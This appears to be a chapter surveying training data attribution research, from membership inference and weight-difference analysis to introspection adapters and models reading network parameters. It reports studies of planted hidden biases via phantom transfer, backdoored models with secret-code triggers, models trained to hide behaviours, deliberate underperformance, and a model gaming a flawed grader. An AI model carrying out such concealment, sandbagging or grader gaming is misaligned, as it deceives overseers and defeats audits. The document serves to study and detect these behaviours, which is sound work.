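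### A test with invented articles

In *DataDignity*, Microsoft researchers Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often search finds the right source when resemblance is misleading. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them, so the models could have learned these "facts" only from that text. The researchers also wrote five short-answer questions about each article and kept the questions out of the training text.

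They made three kinds of rewritten article:

- **Paraphrases** keep the facts but change the wording.
- **Retro-generated articles** start from the questions and answers and put the same facts in a new context.
- **Anti-documents** keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

For example, if an article says an invented cheese comes from a certain village, its anti-document might describe the same cheese in the same style without naming the village. A method that detects only shared topics will rank both highly.

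The researchers asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. A method succeeded if its top ten documents included the original article or a version with the same facts. The best of eleven search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time on average.

Two new methods did better. SteerFuse combines embedding search with the target's activations. It averages the activations the target produces while reading a document, and checks whether they point in the direction that would make the words of the response more likely. This raised the success rate to 42.3%. The other method, ScoringModel, is a small network trained on responses whose source is known. It gives each pair of response $r$ and document $D$ a score $s(r,D)$, and training reduces the loss

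$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)} + \sum_{D \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(r,D)}},$$

where $D^+$ is the true source and $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of wrong documents that includes anti-documents. The loss is low only when the true source scores well above the documents that resemble it. ScoringModel succeeded 52.2% of the time on articles it hadn't seen in training.

That is a large improvement, but an auditor who read all ten suggestions would still find no valid source in almost half of the cases. ScoringModel also needs many examples of responses with known sources. The researchers had these examples because they invented the articles, but nobody has them for ordinary training data.

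Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier define their task as finding the documents that best support a response. They describe influence methods as answering a separate, causal question. The two questions are unusually close for their invented articles, since a correct answer almost certainly came from some version of the article. But each model trained on several versions of the same facts, so removing the top-ranked version might not change the answer. Yu and colleagues' retraining tests on encyclopedia facts showed that the two questions can have very different answers in ordinary data. A high rank in *DataDignity* is therefore evidence that a document supports the answer, but not that the document caused it.

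### Asking a language model to judge the documents

A judge is a language model that reads a training document and a description of a behaviour, then rates how strongly the document would teach that behaviour. The judge runs once per document and doesn't need access to the target model. It can find documents that share no words with the target's output. Someone investigating why a model flatters its users could ask the judge to look for examples in which an assistant praises poor work on any subject.

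A judge's rating, like a guess about a neuron, is a prediction based on what the judge knows about models in general. Such predictions can still be useful. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024) compared gradient-based scores with scores obtained by prompting a language model. The two correlated well when the task resembled the training data in type and content, and fine-tuning on examples chosen by either method gave similar performance.

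Judging is harder when no single document shows the trait. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) studies this problem using a setup called phantom transfer. The experimenters tell a teacher model to like something, such as Ronald Reagan, and then have it answer ordinary questions unrelated to him. They delete any answer that openly refers to Reagan and train a student model on the rest. The student still comes to like Reagan.

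The study used four subjects: Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. The figures below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI system. Teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart, an answer to the same question without the instruction, so the researchers could swap documents instead of just deleting them. In one test, they replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones. In another, they started with clean answers and replaced half with poisoned ones. The table shows how often the student then mentioned the subject.

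| How the researchers chose the documents | 1% of poisoned data made clean | 50% of clean data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

The rate was 63% with all the poisoned answers in place. The judge's choices lowered it by 9 points, compared with 2 for random choices and 26 for MAGIC, which estimates each document's effect on one particular training run. SwapMagic, the study's new method, lowered it by 32 points. When SwapMagic chose half of the poisoned answers to add to clean data, the rate was slightly higher than with all of them, so the other half contributed little or may even have weakened the effect.

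In a broader comparison of ways to remove a known trait, however, MAGIC and the judge gave the largest reductions. Some of the benefit of swapping came from adding clean answers, since random swaps helped too.

A language-model judge needs a description of the trait to look for, which an auditor may not have. Rosser and colleagues introduced GradDiff, a gradient-based method that looks for the hidden trait without such a description and labels the patterns it finds. For the four datasets, the labels were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, and each fit the dataset's hidden subject. Labels from a similar method, ActDiff, were less clearly connected to the subjects.

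According to Barlark, the researchers call phantom transfer an unrealistically favourable test, because the effects of changing the data are unusually easy to estimate. The methods also took a lot of computation, and early results in more realistic settings were negative. GradDiff's success on four planted traits is therefore weak evidence that it would find an unplanned trait in a commercial model.

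### Why one document at a time may not be enough

A signal too weak to detect in any single document can be clear across the whole dataset. Suppose 50% of a clean teacher's answers contain a harmless phrase, and 55% of a biased teacher's do. Finding the phrase in one answer is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote it. But in a set of 4,000 answers, we would expect 2,000 to contain the phrase if the clean teacher wrote them and 2,200 if the biased one did. Such a count typically varies by about 32 by chance, so a difference of 200 would be obvious.

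*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) used this principle to find hidden traits with ordinary text embeddings. The researchers combined the embeddings of a whole poisoned dataset, compared the result with a clean model's answers to the same prompts, and looked for the words closest to the difference. When they had a clean version of the teacher, a word related to the hidden subject was almost always among the 20 closest. The method did worse when the teacher was unknown, but was still well above chance.

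This method identifies a suspicious dataset but not the documents responsible. It also detects only the subject, so data arguing against Reagan might look the same as data arguing for him. In the datasets tested, every answer came from a teacher with a single bias. The signal would presumably be weaker if most of the data were clean.

Filtering can fail on less artificial data too. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers tried to remove broad behaviours from a model by removing the fine-tuning examples that caused them. They looked for these examples with several methods, including a language-model judge (Gemini 3 Flash) that read every document and a simple classifier trained on activations. Removing the examples these methods picked often worked less well than removing examples at random.

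*why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* considers several explanations for failures of this kind. One is that filters miss examples containing very mild versions of the trait, which the model then generalises into stronger ones. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from data written by a model that started from the same parameters, even if the data is unrelated to the trait. A more perceptive judge might catch the mild examples, but it may not help with subliminal learning, because the text may contain nothing for it to detect.

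### Calculating influence on a smaller model

Gradients take less computation for a small model because it has fewer parameters. A researcher can therefore score the training data with a small model, called a proxy, and use the ranking for a large one. Researchers use an open surrogate in the same way to explain how a closed model uses its prompt, but a proxy has to give a similar ranking of training examples to the large model's.

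*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) introduced IProX, a method for building a proxy model designed to preserve the target model's influence scores. For a target with 3 billion parameters, calculating influence directly took about 90 minutes. IProX's proxies took 38 to 44 minutes, about the same as an existing model with 1 billion parameters, which took about 40. Their intended advantage over the existing model is that they choose better data for the target.

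The IProX tests concern data selection, where the aim is to find examples that make a fine-tuned model perform well. Many different sets of examples can do that, so a useful proxy doesn't have to pick the same documents as the target would. An auditor tracing a particular answer needs much closer agreement, especially at the top of the ranking. For example, if both models' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, their lists of the top 1% of documents will have only slightly more than half of their entries in common.

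A small proxy might favour documents with matching words and miss ones that influence the large model through their ideas, since Anthropic's 2023 study found that influential documents shift from sharing phrases to sharing themes as models grow. *Under the Influence* also found that the kinds of relevant example that influence functions identify, and their proportion, depend on the model's size. They also vary with the attribution method and the behaviour under study.

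Even models of the same size can give different results. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how much training on each number in the lists would push a model towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh model on the same lists but masked the numbers estimated to push it away from that answer, so that it didn't learn to predict them. Masking numbers chosen this way could change the model's stated favourite.

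The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order. Long and Paulo call these results preliminary and say they don't know why the effect occurs. Random numbers are an extreme case, because they have no meaning that would link them to elephants in every model. A document stating that caciocavallo is Italian probably has a more consistent effect across models. But for traits that spread through subliminal learning, a proxy may be a poor guide to which data is responsible.

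### How far attribution methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth tested whether these methods find the same documents. If they do, a researcher could use the one that needs the least compute. The study compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the target's activations, separate text encoders and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, each method scored the same 1,000 documents.

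One of their tests asks whether one method's scores can predict another's choices. For a given query, they take two documents, $a$ and $b$, and use the difference in method $i$'s scores to predict which document method $j$ ranks higher:

$$P(j \text{ ranks } a \text{ above } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\,(s_i(a) - s_i(b))}}.$$

They fit the number $w$ separately for each query using 1,600 pairs, then tested it on another 400, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, most pairs of methods did better than chance, but only pairs of a shared-word method and a text encoder exceeded 65%. Correlations between complete rankings were also weak across families, and negligible between gradient methods and text encoders.

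The results were similar across models, so the disagreement between methods isn't specific to one model. Much of it arises because the methods judge similarity differently. Keyword search often matched repeated prompt templates, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Other methods grouped examples by the kind of response, sometimes even when the topics were unrelated. For example, they placed refusals of unsafe requests near answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

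Schoenegger and Roth also found that simple gradient methods could predict the pairwise choices of full influence functions well, despite a negligible correlation between their complete rankings. They conclude that one method may be a useful substitute for another even when the rankings correlate poorly. However, the fitted $w$ can be negative, in which case the test counts a reversed ranking as a good prediction. For a single query, Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on pairs, is related to the accuracy by

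$$|\tau| \approx 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore means a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high on every query but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others. The method that uses less compute can then safely replace the other only if the user knows which queries fall into each group, and finding out requires some scores from the method that uses more.

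Researchers commonly narrow down the data with a search that takes little compute before running a gradient method. Low agreement between the two also means that the search may discard documents the gradient method would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that disagreement between methods also makes it easy to choose one in bad faith. If four methods ranked documents independently, the chance that at least one would put a given document in the bottom half would be $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. A company could therefore nearly always find a method that made an author's book look unimportant. The author could likewise look for a method that ranked the book highly, since trying four methods raises the chance of a top-1% ranking from 1% to about 4%. Real methods agree somewhat, so these figures exaggerate the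 problem, but there are also far more than four methods to choose from.

The parties to a dispute can prevent this by naming the method before anyone calculates a score, or by reporting results from every family of methods. If the families give a document conflicting scores, averaging them won't show which family is right about the model. Finding out requires a removal test that covers the document and any others containing the same information.

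## Inferring training data that was never published

Retraining, influence functions and document search all require the training data, and most companies don't publish theirs. An outsider has only the model's answers and, for an open model, its parameters. From these, researchers try to work out whether the training data included a particular document, in what proportions the developer mixed different sources, and what the model learned in fine-tuning. This isn't attribution, because a document can be in the training data without affecting a given answer. With large language models, it is hard even to show that a document was included.

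### Testing whether a document was included

Membership inference means guessing whether a model was trained on a given example. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained one model to recognise how another model's predictions differ between inputs it was trained on and inputs it wasn't. They tested this on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone was in it would reveal that they had been a patient.

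Training lowers a language model's loss on the training text, so a low loss is the main clue that a document was included. But some texts, such as a standard legal disclaimer, are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss proves little. An attack called Zlib therefore compares the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, which is also small for repetitive text. Stronger attacks train some reference models with the document and others without it, then check which group's losses on the document are more like the target model's. Like datamodels, these attacks require many models trained on random parts of a dataset.

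Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether weak results on language models came from weak attacks. They trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each attack. When the target model made a single pass through its training data, as large models commonly do, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 made almost no difference.

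A single pass through the training data gives each document only one chance to change the parameters, and a second pass makes the document's presence much easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, detection had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass. When Hayes and colleagues instead used two passes through half the data, keeping total training constant, the AUC rose to 0.744.

Membership is also hard to define for text. If the training data includes a press release but not a news story that quotes most of it, the story is still partly a member. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found substantial overlap of this kind between the training and held-out portions of the Pile, a public text collection.

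### How mismatched texts inflated the results

To test an attack, researchers need documents that were in the training data and similar ones that weren't. The WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so an attack can score well by detecting how old an article is.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this problem was by ignoring the target model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's articles. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, it identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which used the model. Checking only whether an article mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%. Such blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets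 tested.

Choosing texts of nearly the same age doesn't fully solve the problem. In one dataset of scientific papers, those from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to one conference. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline both fell in March.

Removing duplicates can also create a difference between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice in a collection. If both copies land in the training set, removing duplicates leaves one, but if both land in the held-out set, both survive when researchers check that set for duplicates only against the training set. Repeated rare documents are then more common among non-members, and a classifier can learn this without using the model.

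Their solution is to use a model saved partway through training. Documents it has already processed are members, and documents still to come are non-members. Because the developer shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues confirmed that blind classifiers could do no better than guessing at which group a document belonged to. They then tried six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

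### What current attacks can detect

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test, which also covers later stages of training. They tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. Zlib, one of the simplest attacks, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. The best of three attacks trained on labelled examples only equalled it.

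The averages hide large differences between types of text. The table gives the average AUC of the more effective attacks and how often each member occurred in the training data.

| Type of text | AUC | Average copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems in a step-by-step format | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 6 |
| Competition maths problems in a step-by-step format | 0.74 | 1.5 |
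| General web pages | 0.62 | 9 |
| Maths questions from a web forum | 0.61 | 6 |
| Web pages about maths | 0.57 | 1 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Purpose-built maths problems are easy to detect, so membership inference is much more useful for checking whether a model trained on a set of problems like these than for checking whether it trained on someone's research paper. Their subject doesn't explain why they are easy to detect, since web pages about maths are not. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since the general web pages had the most copies.

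The scores for ordinary text are slightly higher than those on Pythia, perhaps because some of the models are larger, or because Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared many phrases with the training data. This filtering removed near-copies from only one group, so the members may be more familiar to the models for reasons other than membership. A blind classifier based on word counts did no better than chance, but it wouldn't necessarily detect such a difference.

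Dropping the matching of members and non-members changed AUCs by up to 0.42, in both directions. On web pages about maths, it raised the AUC of an attack based on the loss alone by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. A badly matched test can therefore make an attack look better or worse than it is.

An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support a claim that a particular document was in the training data. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are members, and that members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members, the attack would flag about 16 members and 45 non-members.

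To prove in court that a company trained on their work, someone using a membership inference attack would also have to show how often the attack flags a document the model never trained on, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An outsider can't do this, because it requires either knowing what was in the training set or retraining the model without the document.

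The paper suggests three better kinds of evidence: planted text (known as canaries), watermarked data, and getting the model to reproduce the work. To plant text, an author could write 1,000 random sentences, publish one chosen at random, and keep the rest private. A model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a lower loss on it than on all the others. But the author has to publish the sentence before the company collects its data.

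### Finding data that would do the same job

Companies often publish both a base model and a version fine-tuned from it, without the fine-tuning data. The difference between the two sets of parameters shows which way the fine-tuning data moved the model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this difference to pick public documents that would move the base model in the same direction. Their method, developed at Cornell and called SELECT, works as follows:

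1. Collect a large pool of public text and have the fine-tuned model label it. For a news classifier, this means assigning each passage to a news category.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each labelled passage, using only the model's last layer, and compress it to 4,096 numbers.
3. Measure how well training on the passage would move the base parameters $\theta_0$ towards the fine-tuned ones $\theta_f$,

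$$-\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0).$$

4. Add passages one at a time, each time taking into account the gradients of those already chosen, so that their combined effect points towards $\theta_f$.

Step 3 has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the gradient. The researchers also repeat the measurement at points on a straight line between the two models, because a passage's gradient changes during training.

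In the main test, the fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-2 trained on 10,000 examples from AG News, a set of news stories in four categories. SELECT picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained a new model on them. They repeated the test with DBPedia, which has factual articles in 14 categories, and with IMDB film reviews.

| Training data for the new model | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
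|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 66% | 40% | 55% |
| Passages with the best individual scores | 48% | 20% | 53% |
| SELECT | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| The true data | 88% | 88% | 81% |

SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap between random passages and the true data on AG News, and 41% and 33% on the other two tasks. Step 4 was essential, because picking the passages with the best individual scores did worse than picking at random. Those passages tended to resemble each other, so the model learned less from them.

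Even a new model trained on random passages reached 66% accuracy on AG News, where guessing would give about 25%, because the fine-tuned model had labeled those passages. The new model therefore learned partly by copying the fine-tuned model's answers, regardless of what the passages were about.

SELECT also worked on Llama models fine-tuned on general text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 with random data to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the true data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, however, choosing the passages that were easiest to predict did almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61).

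### Data that fits and data the developer used

None of the Wikipedia passages came from AG News. A model trained on the passages SELECT chose did much better than one trained on random passages, even though the chosen passages were only slightly more similar to the true data. On a measure of how far apart two datasets are in meaning, the chosen passages were 1.07 from the true data and random passages were 1.11. The distance fell to 0.69 when the researchers replaced all the chosen passages with true examples. SELECT found data that has a similar effect in training, and its success doesn't show that the developer used anything like that data.

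An investigator also can't tell from a good result whether the pool contained the kind of data the developer used. SELECT's choices gave an accuracy of 81.8% when the pool consisted of AG News stories, 79.2% with Wikipedia passages and 36.3% with film reviews. An investigator who had tried only Wikipedia and film reviews might have concluded that the developer used Wikipedia.

Different datasets can produce the same parameters. A model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 9 has one parameter, equal to 4. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 also give 4, so nobody could tell from the parameter which set produced it. A language model has far more parameters, which rules out many more datasets, but SELECT needs only a rough match in direction.

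A competitor who wants to reproduce a model's abilities can use any data that produces them, but an author who suspects infringement needs to know what the developer used. SELECT may still help the author if the true data is in the pool. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the data SELECT chose became more similar to the true data as the true data's share of the pool rose from 10% to about 90%. They suggest that the method might locate real training examples, but say that what it finds may not be the exact data.

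### Estimating the mixture of sources

Knowing the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data can be useful even if the individual documents stay unknown. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from a base model and its fine-tuned version. Like SELECT, WARP compares gradients with the direction of fine-tuning, but it averages the results over each source.

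Saved copies of the model from during fine-tuning would show which sources mattered at each stage, but companies rarely publish them. WARP imitates them by merging the two published models. In the simplest kind of merging, each imitation is a weighted average,

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

with 15 values of $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. At each point, WARP takes sample texts from every source and measures how strongly training on each text would push the model towards its final parameters:

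$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla\ell_i(\tilde\theta_t)\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}, \qquad v_t = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \tilde\theta_t.$$

If texts from one source push strongly in that direction, the source probably made up a large share of the training data. A fixed formula can turn the average scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers get more accurate shares by training a small network to do this, using other models they have fine-tuned on known mixtures.

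They tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned 40 copies of each model on different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average error in the estimated shares, so 0.046 means the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
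| Membership inference on the sample texts | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

With the trained network, WARP's errors were about a quarter lower than membership inference's. On BERT, membership inference beat the fixed formula. GPT-2's mixtures were harder to recover. For the dataset with ten sources, WARP's error was 0.064, barely better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. The imitation checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning, which gave errors of 0.074 and 0.121 with the trained network. Huang and colleagues think this is because real training takes a noisier path.

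WARP requires the parameters of both models, a complete list of the possible sources, and labelled samples from each source (2,500 in total in these tests). The trained network also requires enough data from the same sources to fine-tune dozens of other models. In practice, the complete list of sources may be the hardest of these to obtain. If 30% of a model's training data came from cookery blogs and the list omits them, WARP will divide that 30% among the listed sources.

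The "sources" in these tests were also categories within a single dataset, such as sports and business stories in AG News. A real developer might mix code, forum posts and scientific papers over several stages of training, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work there. Like SELECT, the method also needs a base model, so neither is suited to recovering the data used to train that base model.

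### Training a model to describe what it learned

Someone auditing a fine-tuned model may care more about what it learned than about which documents it was trained on. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. A general-purpose language model can also be used to guess at a model's training data, but this adapter is trained specifically for the task and works only with versions of one base model.

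The researchers first made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a base model, each with a known change $\Delta_i$ to its parameters. They then trained a single adapter $A$ so that, for every version, the model with parameters

$$\theta_0 + \Delta_i + A$$

gives the right description $y_i$ when asked about its training. Since the question and the adapter are the same every time, any difference between the answers has to come from $\Delta_i$. This avoids a weakness of some tests of activation readers, where the reader could guess the answer from the text.

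In one test, each version had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others by asking each one "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well (4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no such triggers.

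In a second test, each version had learned from 100 invented news stories about a single event, and a new adapter had to produce the headline, which wasn't in the stories. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B, while asking the model directly scored 1.00. Even a perfect headline wouldn't show which stories were used, since many others could have taught the model about the same event.

The adapters did little better than no adapter on tasks they hadn't been trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that codes may be inherently harder to recover. A model may check for a code without containing it in a form it can output, just as a program can check a password without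 storing it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and training on more varied behaviours. They also added a second stage of training that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. One of the ten was right 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

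The adapter often draws on its priors and reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, typically ones from the adapter's own training. For instance, it described deliberate underperformance in 33% of its responses about two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 16% of its responses about models with other problems. It can also miss the cause behind the behaviours it reports. One model had learned 52 habits to score well with a flawed automatic grader. The adapter named 16 of them but never mentioned the grader.

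In these tests, researchers had deliberately trained models to show the behaviour they were looking for. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, and measured whether each had become more or less willing than its base model to help with 13 kinds of harmful request. They then trained adapters to report these changes.

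For models and kinds of request that the adapter hadn't trained on, the best adapter design correctly reported "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" 56% of the time for versions of Qwen3-14B. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have been right 48% of the time. For versions of Gemma 3, the figures were 52% and 51%, so the adapter did almost no better than that constant guess. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations did better than the adapter on familiar models but worse on new ones. The classifier can only choose a label, though, while the adapter can also describe how the model's behaviour has changed.

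## What a language model can read from another network's parameters

Goel and colleagues' adapter and WARP's network both had to learn their task from many example models. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried a general-purpose language model without this preparation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the parameters of small networks as text and asked what each network had learned to do. They call this weight-space programming, a term that also covers editing networks and writing new ones. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, matched one of Astra's edits with only a couple of minutes of ordinary optimisation.

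Reading parameters doesn't require running the target. Deletion tests and activation readers reveal only what the target does on the prompts someone thought to try. A reader of parameters could in principle find a behaviour without knowing which prompt triggers it.

### Naming a game from the first layer

The MIT researchers tested four kinds of reading.

| What Astra had to identify | Parameters | Tools | Result |
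|---|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 17,253 | None | Right for 4 of 4 networks |
| The shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | None | Right for 3 of 3 networks |
| The language a text model learned from | 7.2 million | Python | Right in 6 of 6 attempts |
| Which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Right in 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python, running the models | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |

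In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the MIT post presents two techniques as one. Astra worked from numbers in its prompt only in the first two tests. In the others, it wrote programs to analyse the parameters, as a human engineer would.

The four game networks played Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) checked that the four prompts were identical apart from the parameters. Each included the question "Which game was it trained on?" and did not allow code or calculators. Astra named Breakout with 99% confidence.

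The prompts did label the inputs, however. For each cell of a 10-by-10 grid, the network receives five numbers, which record things like whether the cell contains the player, a moving object or an obstacle. That makes 500 inputs. Each one feeds 32 units in the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters belong to a particular kind of object in a particular place. The overall size of the parameters attached to input $i$ is

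$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{ij}^2},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the parameter that connects input $i$ to unit $j$. In the Breakout network, the large values for the player lie along the bottom row of the grid. A player that stays on the bottom row is probably a paddle, and a game with a paddle at the bottom is probably Breakout.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) did this calculation in three lines of Python and drew the results as heatmaps. Goedecke thinks anyone shown the heatmaps could identify at least three of the four games, though a commenter disagreed. The shape test has a similar shortcut. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the last layer of those image generators connects each hidden unit to every pixel, so its parameters are already close to pictures. Astra drew the shapes as outlines, while the generators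 produce filled ones.

Even if Astra used these shortcuts, it wasn't guessing. The best evidence comes from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute. They ran the game test three times per network, and Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were each right 12 times out of 12. When they shuffled the numbers within each layer, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled prompts had the same labels and number of parameters as the originals, so the models must have been using the arrangement of the numbers.

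Weaker models can answer from their priors rather than from the parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named Pac-Man for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Willison got three right answers out of three from Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Over many more runs, Goworek and colleagues found that it named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled networks. It did extract some information from the parameters, but much less reliably than Willison's three runs suggest.

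Goworek and colleagues also designed three new games and trained networks to play them. Astra identified where things were on the board, which a heatmap also shows. It mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game whose mechanics didn't fit. Astra's calculation is impressive for being done without a calculator, but it reveals little more about these networks than Goedecke's three lines of code do.

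### The memory bytes of an Atari console

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT study with Claude Opus 5.5 and a new set of networks. The MIT post had reported one to four attempts at most tasks, with no stated grading rules and no controls for guessing. Kundu wrote the rules for each experiment before sending its first query, made three to five attempts on most networks, and added two controls:

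- **Untrained networks.** These have the same structure as the trained ones but contain only random starting values. The prompt always allowed "untrained" as an answer, so a model that names a task here is guessing.
- **Reordered hidden units.** Kundu changed the order of the units inside a trained network and reconnected them so that it computes exactly the same outputs. A reader who has understood the network should give the same answer.

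The first experiment used networks that play Atari games. Each network receives the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture of the screen, and chooses among the same 18 joystick actions in every game. The inputs have no labels or layout. Claude received a network's 13,586 parameters as text, with no tools and no list of candidate games.

Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It named Pong and Freeway five times out of five, Breakout four times, and Ms. Pac-Man never. For Breakout, its reasoning had two steps:

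1. **Find the bytes the network uses.** Each byte has 64 first-layer parameters. The bytes with the largest overall values of $s_i$ were 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103, and the ones Claude singled out matched this ranking almost exactly.
2. **Remember what those bytes hold.** Claude recalled that Breakout stores the ball's horizontal position in byte 99 and its vertical position in byte 101. Published annotations of Atari memory confirm this.

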